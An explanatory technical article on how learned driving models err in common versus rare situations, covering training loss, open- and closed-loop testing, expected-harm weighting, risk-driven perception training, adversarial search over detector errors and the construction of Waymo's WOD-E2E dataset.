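# Measuring and reducing centre and tail errors in learned driving models

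## What centre and tail mean in a driving model

A learned driving model is a computer program, nearly always a neural network, that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into a decision about how the vehicle should move. Engineers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it reproduces recorded driving well, rather than writing driving rules by hand. Most recorded driving looks alike, with a marked lane, decent weather and another car some way ahead. These common situations make up the centre of the model's inputs. The tail consists of a great many situations that are each rare, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light. A model makes errors in both, and better driving in the centre does not guarantee better driving in the tail.

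### From sensor readings to a path

The traditional design splits driving into four jobs. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar) to locate lanes, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where the other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. A learned network can do any of the four jobs, with hand-written software doing the rest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits this modular design with clear objectives and with failures that engineers can interpret. The design is weak where the modules connect. A perception module may do well on a detection measure that has little bearing on planning, since missing a parked car across the street can lower its score as much as missing the car directly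 ahead.

In an end-to-end system, one trainable model turns sensor data into driving decisions. It usually also receives the vehicle's own speed and recent motion, and often a map or a route command such as "turn left". It outputs either steering and throttle values or waypoints, which are positions the vehicle should reach at set times. A separate controller then follows the waypoints. Waypoints have become the usual choice in research, according to Guan and colleagues, partly because software can check a path for collisions before the vehicle drives it. Many end-to-end systems still compute lane maps and lists of objects, but engineers train these parts to improve the final plan. When an end-to-end system fails, it can be harder to tell whether it missed a cyclist, misjudged where the cyclist was going or chose a bad path.

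*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names two main ways to train an end-to-end model: reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and reward, and imitation learning, where it copies recorded driving. Imitation is the more common, and Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, give a compact version of it. Each training example i holds a camera image oᵢ, a route command cᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert driver took. Training looks for the parameters θ of a network F that minimise

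(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ ),

where N is the number of examples and ℓ, the loss, measures how far the network's action lies from the expert's. The usual ℓ is the squared difference. The whole expression is the expected loss: the average training error, with each situation counting as often as it occurs. Nothing in it refers to danger. A frame of empty motorway weighs exactly as much as the frame before a collision.

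### Two kinds of test

The easiest way to test a learned driving model is to run it on recordings it did not train on and compare its output with what the driver did. This is an open-loop test, because the output never moves the vehicle. For models that output a path, the standard score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions at the same moments. A five-second path with four points per second gives twenty distances to average. If each predicted position is half a metre to the right of the recorded one, the ADE is 0.5 m whether there is an empty shoulder or a parked lorry on that side.

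In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a real or simulated vehicle, so each error changes what the model receives next. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the model receives images of a kind that careful human drivers seldom record, and its next output may be worse. A model's results on the two kinds of test can be only weakly related. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared their squared steering error on recordings with the share of trips they completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plausible but at best incomplete explanation is that small errors that alternate left and right cancel out, while a steady error to one side takes the car off the road. When the team added up speed-weighted errors over consecutive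 frames to capture this effect, the resulting score did not predict driving any better.

### A model that always answers "straight"

Steering is the simplest example of how a driving model can have a low average error and still drive badly. Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues recorded more than 200 hours of driving on motorways, country roads and city streets around Paris for *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018). Over 90% of the steering-wheel angles were within 10 degrees of straight ahead, which is about half a degree at the road wheels. *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) shows the same concentration near zero in two other datasets, with fewer samples at larger angles.

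Suppose that 95 frames out of 100 call for no steering and five call for 20 degrees. A model that always steers straight has an average error of one degree. So does a model that is one degree off in every frame, but only the second model gets round the bend. Their mean squared errors are 20 and 1, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Training on squared error therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model learns to turn. *Experiments in Autonomous Driving Through Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a network trained this way that gave practically the same near-straight command for every image.

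How well a model scores by always predicting "straight" also depends on the road. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) reports results on a public steering dataset from the online school Udacity that includes some very tight turns. Always answering zero gave a root-mean-square error of 0.2076, against 0.0709 to 0.1123 for three trained networks. The constant answer's error was therefore only about two to three times as large, even though it ignores the road altogether.

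A closed-loop test is much stricter. Toromanoff and colleagues built a simulator that warps each image from a real recording to match the position the car would have reached under the network's steering. Whenever the car strays more than a metre from the human driver's path, the simulator puts it back and counts six seconds of lost autonomy. Always steering straight ahead gave 14% autonomy on motorways and country roads and 0% in sharp turns. A network trained on the full, unbalanced recording reached 98.7% and 73.7%, which means about 5 interventions in 39 minutes on the faster roads and about 21 in 8 minutes of sharp turns. Removing some of the straight frames before training improved the results in turns. The mean distance from the human path can mislead even in this simulator, because every intervention resets the distance to zero. In sharp turns it was 35 cm for the always-straight baseline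 and 30 cm for the trained network.

### Frequency, error and harm

Rare situations, large errors and serious accidents lie in the tails of three different distributions, and they overlap only in part. People use "tail" for all three as if they were the same events.

A rare situation can be easy. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of unusual scenes published by the robotaxi company Waymo. In one scene, a construction vehicle moves slowly ahead of the car, and the right response is to follow it carefully. The model's planned path matched the one that human raters had graded best, and it received the full 10 points. The scene requires little that a model couldn't learn from ordinary traffic.

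Large errors also occur in ordinary situations. Codevilla and colleagues examined two of their models that had similar average prediction error. One made a large steering mistake in a turn, a routine part of town driving. It crashed in every trial, typically by turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A similar weakness appeared on a large set of real dashboard videos, where networks had to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. The simplest of three networks was correct in 78.0% of all frames, 90.0% of the straight ones and 32.4% of the turns. The best network beat it by 0.4 percentage points on straights and by 18.3 points in turns.

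Finally, a large error can be harmless. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car that may merge into the lane on its left or on its right. The two merges can have the same error when measured against a recording in which the driver did neither. If the left lane is empty and another car occupies the right one, only the merge to the right causes a collision. A recorded path is what one driver did on one occasion, and other paths may have been just as good.

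The mismatch between loss and harm can also lead training to favour the harmful answer. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) describes an obstacle that some drivers pass on the left and others on the right. Say that half swerve two metres left and half swerve two metres right. A model that always goes left has a mean squared error of 8 (zero half of the time, 16 the other half). A model that drives straight at the obstacle has an error of 4, the lowest that any single answer can achieve. A known fix for this particular problem is to let the model output several candidate paths with probabilities. But the example shows that a lower expected loss can go with greater harm even where data are plentiful.

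The mean is a poor summary of the distribution of errors, and quantiles help. The 90% quantile of a set of errors is the value that 90% of them do not exceed. In the steering example with 100 frames, the always-straight model has a 90% quantile of zero degrees and a 99% quantile of 20, so its large errors show up only at the higher quantile. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average of the errors in a stated worst share, such as the worst 5%.

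### Why there are so many rare cases

Engineers group similar driving situations into named scenario classes, such as "debris in the lane", so that they can count errors separately for each class. Xu and colleagues use eleven, including construction, cyclists, special vehicles and cut-ins, where another vehicle swerves into the car's lane. Each class is still broad. Their debris class includes animals, large boxes, broken glass, flooded roads and roadside fires, and a model that brakes correctly for a box may not respond correctly to a flood.

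Dividing situations into finer classes leaves many classes with few examples, as a Zipf distribution illustrates. In this distribution, the class at rank r in order of frequency occurs in proportion to 1/r, so the tenth most common class occurs a tenth as often as the most common. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical recording of 100,000 situations divided into 10,000 classes. Real traffic may follow a different distribution.

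| Rank of the class | Share of all situations | Expected examples in 100,000 | Share covered by this and all commoner classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 10,217 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 1.02% | 1,022 | 29.9% |
| 100 | 0.102% | 102 | 53.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0102% | 10 | 76.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00102% | 1 | 100% |

The 9,000 rarest classes together account for almost a quarter of all situations, yet none of them has more than about ten expected examples. For the very rarest, there is a 36% chance that the recording contains no example. Fixing one such class therefore barely reduces the total error, and the next drive will probably contain a different one. The severity of this problem depends heavily on how steeply the curve falls. If frequency fell as 1/r^1.5, the hundred most common classes would cover 93% of situations instead of 53%.

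Scenario classes also show why expected loss favours the centre. Expected loss equals Σₖ pₖLₖ, where pₖ is the share of class k in the data and Lₖ is the average loss within it. If a class has a share of 0.03% and a loss a hundred times as high as everywhere else, halving its loss lowers the total by about 1.5%, which is about as much as cutting the loss in everyday driving by 1.5%. Because the training objective gives little preference to improving the rare class, networks tend to learn rare cases slowly.

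### Where the centre ends

No natural line separates the centre from the tail, so the tail's size and difficulty depend on how it is selected. For Waymo's dataset, Xu and colleagues applied selection rules to 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, which left 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of that, or 0.03% of the original miles. Without this review, the tail would have been about three times as large and presumably easier, since the reviewers' task was to remove scenes that were not unusual.

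What counts as centre or tail also depends on the variable used to define them. By steering angle, straight roads belong to the centre and sharp bends to the tail. But the car moves straight ahead in most of Waymo's unusual scenes, so a tail defined by steering would miss much of a tail defined by what is on the road. The division also varies by place, since cable cars are unusual in most cities but routine on some streets in San Francisco. Researchers sometimes remove situations from the data before separating centre from tail. Toromanoff and colleagues wanted a lane-keeping system, so they removed all frames in which the driver was signalling a turn or a lane change, along with very slow driving. Their results therefore don't apply to junctions, in either the centre or the tail.

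The same network can look finished or unfinished depending on how its results are grouped. The network trained on the unbalanced Paris recording reached 99.3% autonomy in town, 98.7% on faster roads and 73.7% in sharp turns. Weighted by the length of the test drives, these results average about 97%. Reporting only that average treats the sharp turns as part of the centre, where they have little effect because they account for only 8 of the 103 minutes of testing.

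## Deciding which errors matter for safety

Splitting results by situation shows where a model is weak. To decide which weakness to fix first, safety engineers rank weaknesses by expected harm, which combines how often a situation comes up, how often the system fails in it and how much damage a failure does.

### Expected harm

For scenario classes numbered k = 1, 2 and so on, the expected harm per situation is

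H = Σₖ pₖ qₖ hₖ,

where pₖ is the share of driving that class k takes up, qₖ is the conditional failure rate (the probability that the system fails, given that a situation of this class has occurred) and hₖ is the average harm per failure. Expected loss has the same form, with the mean error Lₖ in place of qₖhₖ. That substitution can reverse the ranking of the classes, as an invented example shows.

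| Class | Share of driving | Mean error | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Share of total error | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.5 m | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 97.4% | 0.3% |
| Uncommon | 0.97% | 1.2 m | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Rare | 0.03% | 5 m | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The rare class accounts for about 0.3% of the mean error and 99% of the harm. Halving the error in ordinary driving would cut the mean error almost in half, but total harm would fall by less than 0.2%, even if the ordinary failure rate also halved.

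Now suppose that engineers improve the model until it fails on the rare class once in 100,000 times, the same rate as on the uncommon class. Total harm drops by 99%. The rare class then causes about 9% of the remaining harm, the uncommon class 60% and ordinary driving 31%. The rare class causes more than half of the harm only if its failure rate is above roughly 1 in 10,000. So "the danger is in the tail" is a finding about a given system and can stop being true after a successful fix. Supporting it requires failure rates for each class, because rarity alone doesn't establish it.

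### Where the numbers come from

BMW used a more detailed version of this sum for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, split the harm of a failure into the probability of a collision, p_c, and the probability of an injury given a collision, p_i. For brief events, such as another car cutting in, the injury rate is

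λ = (λₛ · p_b) · p_c · p_i,

where λₛ is the number of such events per hour and p_b is the probability that the system responds dangerously to one. Following a lorry is different, because the system can fail at any moment while it lasts. There the first bracket becomes pₛ · λ_b, the share of driving time multiplied by the rate of dangerous behaviour per hour.

The harm weights of 1, 2 and 10 in the invented example are value judgements, because they set how many minor injuries count as much as one serious injury. Werling and colleagues avoid weights by keeping separate rates for light-or-worse, severe-or-worse and fatal injuries, each of which must be lower than the human rate by a safety factor. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also sets a tolerable rate for each level of severity.

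Each factor needs its own data. For exposure, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) counts encounters per hour in recorded driving by searching for combinations of tags such as "leading vehicle" and "driving slower". For severity, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) recommends the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, which crash statistics can link to a range of injuries. Exposure seems harder than severity to guess from a description. In *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that help with hazard analysis, a simple set of rules beat 12 of 18 model configurations at grading severity, partly by using the speed difference between vehicles, but similar rules lost to all 18 at grading exposure.

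The exposure figure also depends on the system being assessed. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises this objection to estimates based on experienced human drivers. For instance, a car that leaves long gaps will probably have more vehicles cut in front of it than those drivers did.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong expected harm within a class. Suppose half of all debris encounters happen at night, with a failure rate of 2% and a harm of 20 per failure. In the daytime half, there are no failures, and a failure would cause no harm. Averaged over all encounters, the failure rate is 1% and the harm of a failure is 10, which multiply to 0.1. The true expected harm per encounter is 0.2, twice as much, because the failures happen where they do the most harm. Werling and colleagues recommend using cautious estimates or smaller classes when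 several factors depend on a common variable.

### Thresholds and persistence

Harm does not rise in proportion to error. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 20.7 m. If a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead and the perception module detects them 0.2 seconds late, the car still stops 1.5 m short. With a delay of 0.4 seconds it hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h, and with 0.8 seconds at about 35 km/h. At 1.3 seconds it hits them at the full 50 km/h, and further delay does not increase the impact speed.

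The harm from a delay is therefore zero at first, then rises steeply, then levels off. How much an extra tenth of a second matters depends on how long the delay already is. With a loss that penalises every tenth equally, much of the training would go towards reducing delays that don't affect the outcome.

How long an error lasts also matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the software that remembers objects from one camera frame to the next, drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections. By the study's calculation, five further misses lead to a crash. A detector that misses the vehicle in one frame out of ten, independently each time, has a one in 100 trillion chance of missing fourteen given frames in a row. A detector with a tenth as many misses would be far more dangerous if low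 sun caused them all to occur in long runs.

A perception system can also keep detecting an object that doesn't exist. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example from nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving, in which a phantom object stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. A phantom that lasts this long could slow the car considerably on an open road, whereas a planner may ignore one that lasts half a second.

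### Failures that recur

Some failures persist across situations as well as across frames. *Driving The Long Tail*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye (2026), gives the example of a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. This situation is so rare that a model can get it wrong every time with hardly any effect on the expected loss, and the mean time between failures may look acceptable too. But such a model would endanger every fallen rider it encountered, whatever the weather or the colour of the motorcycle.

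Part of this complaint is that expected loss and mean time between failures don't account for how bad a failure is, which the harm weight hₖ corrects. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also argue that a system must be safe across the whole range of scenarios. Expected harm is still an average, so it can be low even when a system is unsafe in some of them.

A hypothetical safety budget shows how tolerable failure rates can differ between common and rare scenarios. Suppose each scenario class may cause at most one severe injury per 100 million hours. Cut-ins happen once an hour, and one dangerous response in a hundred causes a severe injury, so the system may respond dangerously to at most one cut-in in a million. A fallen rider appears once in 100,000 hours, and 80% of failures cause a severe injury, so the system may fail in at most one of 800 such encounters. If fallen riders appeared only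 once in 100 million hours, the system could fail every time and stay within the budget.

Werling and colleagues allow for this. For brief events, they set the probability of dangerous behaviour to 1 and accept the risk without further measures if the resulting injury rate is a small fraction of the total allowed. This is a reasonable way to limit total injuries, since the effort can prevent more harm elsewhere, but it is harder to defend to the rider, whom a human driver would probably have seen. In practice, an estimate of one event in 100 million hours is also very uncertain, and a fleet that moves to a city with more motorcycles will have more of these failures even if its software doesn't change. A limit on the conditional failure rate of each class, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives as one form of acceptance criterion, protects against both problems, but it requires engineers to spend effort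 on classes that contribute little to the total.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also state that the tail as a whole dominates the safety risk. They give no failure rates by class to support this, and they make the claim while presenting Mobileye's own tool for finding and training on rare scenarios. The claim may well be true of many current systems, but the invented example shows why it needs to be checked by measurement for each one.

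### Judging perception by what the car does next

Standard scores for object detectors take little account of which errors matter for safety. They measure how much each predicted box overlaps the true one, or how far apart the two centres are. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that such measures treat many kinds of error alike. The distance between centres is the same whether a detector places the car ahead half a metre too near or half a metre too far away, but the first error makes the planner leave a little extra room and the second makes it leave less than intended.

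Researchers have tried several ways to make the score reflect the consequences of detection errors. One is to run the planner on the detected objects and again on the true ones, then measure how far the two plans differ. This captures what matters for the system being tested, but the score depends on the planner as well as the detector. If a team replaces the planner, an error that was harmless before may change the plan.

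Geometric rules can identify which errors matter for safety without using a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe missed detections from unsafe ones and excludes hidden objects from its score. It measures the distance to a box's corners because a planner requires the positions of an obstacle's edges. The metric in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* uses simple constraints on the boxes and has the advantage of having been checked against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

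A third approach measures perception errors by how much slowing they cause or require. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* scores a phantom object by the total speed the car would lose because of it, and a missed object by the hardest braking needed to avoid it. Both scores have physical units, so engineers can compare them with what the brakes can deliver and passengers can tolerate. Unlike a single accuracy score, they also keep the two kinds of error separate.

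### Designing a detector around risk

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond scoring perception errors and trains on their consequences. The method starts with a fixed controller that acts on an estimate of the true state s, such as the position and speed of another vehicle. A perception error ε changes the estimate to s + ε. The controller's action then takes the vehicle to a new state, where perception may err again. At the end of the episode, a cost measures how close the vehicle came to failure.

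The risk ρ(s, ε) of an error ε in state s summarises the costs that may follow it. A computer program calculates these costs backwards from the final states, whose costs are known. At each earlier step, it goes through a grid of states and errors, looks up what the controller would do, and combines the costs of the states that could result. Repeating this back to the start gives a distribution of future costs for every pair of state and error. The calculation needs a model of how often perception errors will occur later, which can only be a guess until the perception system exists. Corso and colleagues therefore use the CVaR of the future costs as a cautious summary. A parameter α sets the level of caution. With α = 0 the CVaR is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.9 it is the mean of the worst tenth.

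Risk enters the training in two places. The first is the loss for each example,

L_R = L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s),

where ŝ is the estimated state, L is the usual loss and λ sets the weight of the risk term. The first part pushes every error towards zero, and the second pushes the remaining errors in the less dangerous direction. A simulated pendulum that a motor must keep upright makes the difference visible. When it leans by 0.2 radians, the estimates 0.4 and 0.0 have the same squared error. An estimate of 0.4 still makes the motor push the right way, while an estimate of 0.0 makes it do nothing.

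The second place is the choice of training data. Each state receives the weight

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0),

the gap between the risk of the worst error and the risk of no error. A state in which failure is certain has a high risk but a low weight, because better perception can't change the outcome. In the stopping example, the pedestrian whom the car will hit at 50 km/h in any case would get a low weight, and so would the one far enough away for a late detection to do.

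On the pendulum, the risk term in the loss raised the mean time to failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing the examples by weight raised the mean from 152 steps to 500. Both results use the best of five values of α. The other four values gave between 273 and 438 steps in the second test, with large variation between runs. Performance got worse when α was too high, probably because good perception helps in few states when the calculation always assumes the worst outcome.

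In the larger experiment, a simulated plane used a camera to detect other aircraft and climbed or descended to avoid them. The baseline was a standard object detector trained on 10,000 images with the other aircraft placed uniformly in the field of view. Corso and colleagues tested it in 1,000 nearly head-on encounters, each of which would end in a near mid-air collision (within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally) if the plane did nothing. They trained each version of the detector three times. Adding risk to the loss helped slightly. Choosing the training images by risk reduced near collisions by 33%, and doing both reduced them by 37%.

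Ordinary detection scores barely reflected the change. Precision, the share of reported aircraft that were real, rose from 0.78 for the baseline to 0.79 with both techniques, and recall, the share of real aircraft that the detector found, rose from 0.38 to 0.39. The improved detector found aircraft more reliably when there was just enough time left to escape, rather than simply reporting more aircraft everywhere. A validation set with uniformly placed aircraft contains few such moments.

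How much of this carries over to cars is uncertain. The 37% is a reduction in the failure rate given a dangerous encounter, not in the rate per hour of flight. The method also assumes that perception errors depend only on the current state, which excludes trackers and other systems that combine frames over time. The aircraft problem has few enough variables for a program to search a grid of their values, but a street with twenty road users has far too many. Corso and colleagues suggest learned approximations for larger problems but did not test them.

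The aircraft experiment counts only missed detections as dangerous, on the grounds that a false alarm reduces efficiency but doesn't raise the risk of collision. But in road traffic, a false alarm can cause a collision when another vehicle is close behind.

### Small detector errors that lead to crashes

A perception error model is a program that imitates the mistakes of a particular detector. Engineers can use it to give a planner realistic faulty inputs without running the detector on new camera images. Simple versions shift the true boxes at random and delete some of them. Real detectors make more complicated errors, such as reporting the same car twice at different distances or misjudging the direction of a whole row of parked cars.

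*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to reproduce such patterns for three camera-based detectors. During training, the network receives the true objects in a scene, a map and the boxes the real detector produced. It learns to compress the detector's mistakes into latent codes, which are short lists of numbers, one for each possible object, and to turn the codes back into boxes. It also learns how likely different codes are in a given scene. To produce a new set of plausible mistakes, it samples codes from this learned distribution and decodes them. Because the network processes all objects together, it can produce duplicates, phantoms and errors that affect a whole group of objects.

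The team then searched for the mistakes that would do the most damage. Their program starts from the most typical code for a scene and changes it in small steps that each bring the planned path closer to another road user. Every number in the code must stay within a set number of standard deviations of its mean. The search stops when the planned path hits something or after 100 steps, and the program tries up to five times per scene with different targets. The planner was a simple network trained by imitation to plan three seconds ahead, and the scenes came from nuScenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which the plan led to a collision.

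| Detector imitated | Real detector output | Typical imitated errors | Search within 1 standard deviation | Search within 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

Typical imitated errors gave almost the same collision rate as the real detectors, which suggests that the imitation is good enough for this purpose. The search raised the collision rate by 20% to 33% within the narrow limit and by 65% to 85% within the wide one. For DETR3D, the boxes behind the successful attacks were as accurate as the detector's real mistakes, and sometimes more so. These errors raised the collision rate because of where they fell, and many of them made the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic.

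These numbers are not failure rates for a car. The test was open-loop, so other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the planner did, and a single faulty plan counted as a collision. A real vehicle would plan again a fraction of a second later with new detections, and many of these errors might have disappeared by then. The search also deliberately looks for errors that lead to collisions, without estimating how often they occur. Each number in the code may be plausible by itself while the combination is extremely improbable. A penalty on unlikely codes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The method therefore shows that a planner can fail in a scene, but it doesn't estimate qₖ in the harm formula.

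End-to-end models pose a further difficulty because they may pass information from perception to planning without any boxes that a program could alter. Hanselmann and colleagues leave the extension to end-to-end models for future work.

### The harm in ordinary driving

Sudden braking for an absent or harmless object is mostly an error of the centre, because it usually happens on ordinary roads. It seldom kills people, but it does injure them. US workplace-safety records obtained by the news site TechCrunch list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox robotaxi test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. A contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, and one driver missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event, according to BGR's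 *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* adds that abrupt braking was the most common cause and that phantom debris often triggered it.

Sudden braking also puts people outside the car at risk. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Zoox after two reports that its vehicles had braked suddenly and motorcycles had run into the back of them (The Washington Times, 2024).

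The injury counts don't give a rate, because they come without the distance driven and the reporting rules leave out many cases. Some of the braking may also have been justified. But the counts do show some harm in the centre, and the centre's share of driving multiplies that harm. Werling and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for BMW's system. They may accept the risk of a brief, rare event without countermeasures, but continuous situations such as following another vehicle always need safety requirements, because they take up so much of the operating time. The hazards covered by their requirements include unnecessary braking above the comfort level.

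Needless braking matters more once engineers have reduced failures in the rare class. Suppose the car in the invented example also brakes hard for no reason once in 100,000 ordinary situations, and each event has a harm weight of 0.1, a hundredth of the weight of a failure in the rare class. If the car still fails in the rare class 1 time in 100, needless braking accounts for about 3% of all harm. If engineers reduce that failure rate to 1 in 100,000, needless braking's share rises to about 75%.

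The detector's threshold, the confidence it needs before it reports an object, also links the two kinds of error. Lowering the threshold reduces missed objects but increases phantoms. Suppose that lowering it halves the failure rate in the rare class and makes needless braking ten times as frequent. If the rare class failed once in 100 times before the change, the change prevents about 1.7 times as much harm as it causes. If it failed once in 1,000 times, the change causes about six times as much harm as it prevents.

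## Finding rare cases and building a test set

To estimate how often a system fails on fallen riders or flooded roads, engineers need many recorded examples of each. An ordinary recording contains few or none, so they have to search much larger logs. They define "rare", filter the logs with software, check the results by hand, sort them into scenario classes and split them into training and test sets. Each step can leave out cases that matter, and a model's failures on those missing cases won't lower its test score.

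### Five definitions of rare

Rare means infrequent, but measuring frequency requires choosing what to count. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark 90 classes of object and scene that they considered rare in driving images. Some of these classes are much more common than others. Mostipak, in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, counts about 125,000 annotations of traffic cones, roughly a quarter of the total, while donkeys appear in 9 of 344,966 images. Counting by class also misses common objects in unusual combinations, such as Mostipak's example of a cyclist carrying a ladder. Rare situations can also be easy to handle, like the slow construction vehicle in Waymo's dataset.

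Engineers can also run a model on the logs and keep the situations where its loss, or error, is highest. The selection then depends on the model. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) object in *SAIL*, a study of predicting road users' paths, that a situation that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Suppose that models A and B each fail in 100 of 10,000 situations and share only 20 of these failures. On a test set made of A's failures, A fails every time and B fails 20% of the time, although the two are equally good. The test set also omits the 80 situations in which only B fails. If engineers then retrain A from a different random starting point, it will probably get some of its old failures right by luck, which looks like progress. These problems matter little when the aim is to debug A. For comparisons, pooling the failures of several dissimilar models reduces the bias, though a model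 outside the pool still has an advantage.

Model uncertainty can help find rare cases without a recorded answer to compare against. A common way to estimate it is to train several networks separately and measure how much their outputs differ. The outputs may differ widely in ambiguous but routine scenes, such as when a car at a junction could turn either way, so the method can select these too. It misses scenes where every network makes the same mistake, such as classifying a fallen rider as a patch of tar.

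Engineers often measure potential harm by time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. A car 20 m behind another and approaching it at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. Selecting the shortest times finds dangerous moments, whether common or rare, but also many routine ones, such as the approach to a queue at a red light. It misses hazards that the driver avoided early. It also requires an obstacle with a measurable position, and Xu and colleagues note that a flock of birds hardly has one.

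A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can score how unusual a scene looks. It may find odd scenes that no rule or class describes. But the score depends on the model's training data and the wording of the prompt, rather than on how often such scenes appear in the fleet's logs, so a cable car might score high even in a city where the fleet encounters one every day.

These definitions can be combined, as Rao and colleagues do with prediction error, collision risk and the complexity of a vehicle's motion. The safest definitions for a test set used to compare models are those that don't use any of those models' outputs.

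### How Waymo built WOD-E2E

Xu and colleagues started from driving logs that Waymo's software had labelled with detected objects, their tracks and predicted paths, and a map. They applied rules to these labels to find cases in nine categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles, and manoeuvres on single-lane and on multi-lane roads. The rules cover fairly specific situations, such as people in uniform directing traffic, a cyclist losing control nearby or a car with an open door on a narrow road. For a tenth category, "spotlight", they used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search the logs for particular unusual objects. The eleventh, "others", contains the remaining cases.

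The rules use automatic labels, so an object that the perception software missed completely can't trigger a rule. The filter may still select the scene for another reason, but it is probably least reliable in scenes where the perception software performs worst.

The grouping gives each segment a single category, even though a pedestrian in a construction zone at a junction would fit three. "Spotlight" and "others" also describe how the team found a scene rather than what happens in it. A failure rate on "spotlight" scenes can't go into the expected-harm formula, because nobody can say how often a car meets one.

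In a case study on a recent set of logs, the filters reduced 6,391,012 miles to 6,888, about 0.1%. Human reviewers discarded about 70% of those, so the filters alone would have made a poor test set. The roughly 2,070 miles left were 0.03% of the total. But reviewers saw only footage that had passed the filters, so 0.03% is the share of such situations that Waymo found, and the true share is higher by an unknown amount. If the filters caught half of them, the true share is 0.06%.

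The published dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, or about 22 hours, although the paper gives a total of about 12. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories. Turns at intersections make up about 30% of the data, lane changes 10.3% and motorway on-ramps 1.7%. The car goes straight in most of the rest, including segments where it brakes hard or swerves in an emergency.

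Only a small part of each segment tests anything, so labellers choose one critical moment. They watch the whole segment to understand the event and the right response, look for the earliest frame in which the event is visible, and write down their reasons. They are also told to pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. Xu and colleagues say this is meant to avoid bias from the car's past motion. A model receives four seconds of that motion, which would bias it towards carrying on if the car were still cruising. But the braking also gives the model a hint, since it could plan to keep slowing down because the car is already slowing down, without having recognised the hazard. Raters then graded three possible paths from the critical moment, and these grades are the basis of the RFS, Waymo's score for planned paths.

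### Gemini as a judge of rarity

Xu and colleagues also wanted to show that WOD-E2E contains rarer scenes than other datasets for end-to-end driving. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the scenes in each test set from 0 to 100, based on front-camera images. WOD-E2E scored well above the others, both among the highest-scoring scenes and over the whole test set. The top tenth of its scenes averaged around 93.

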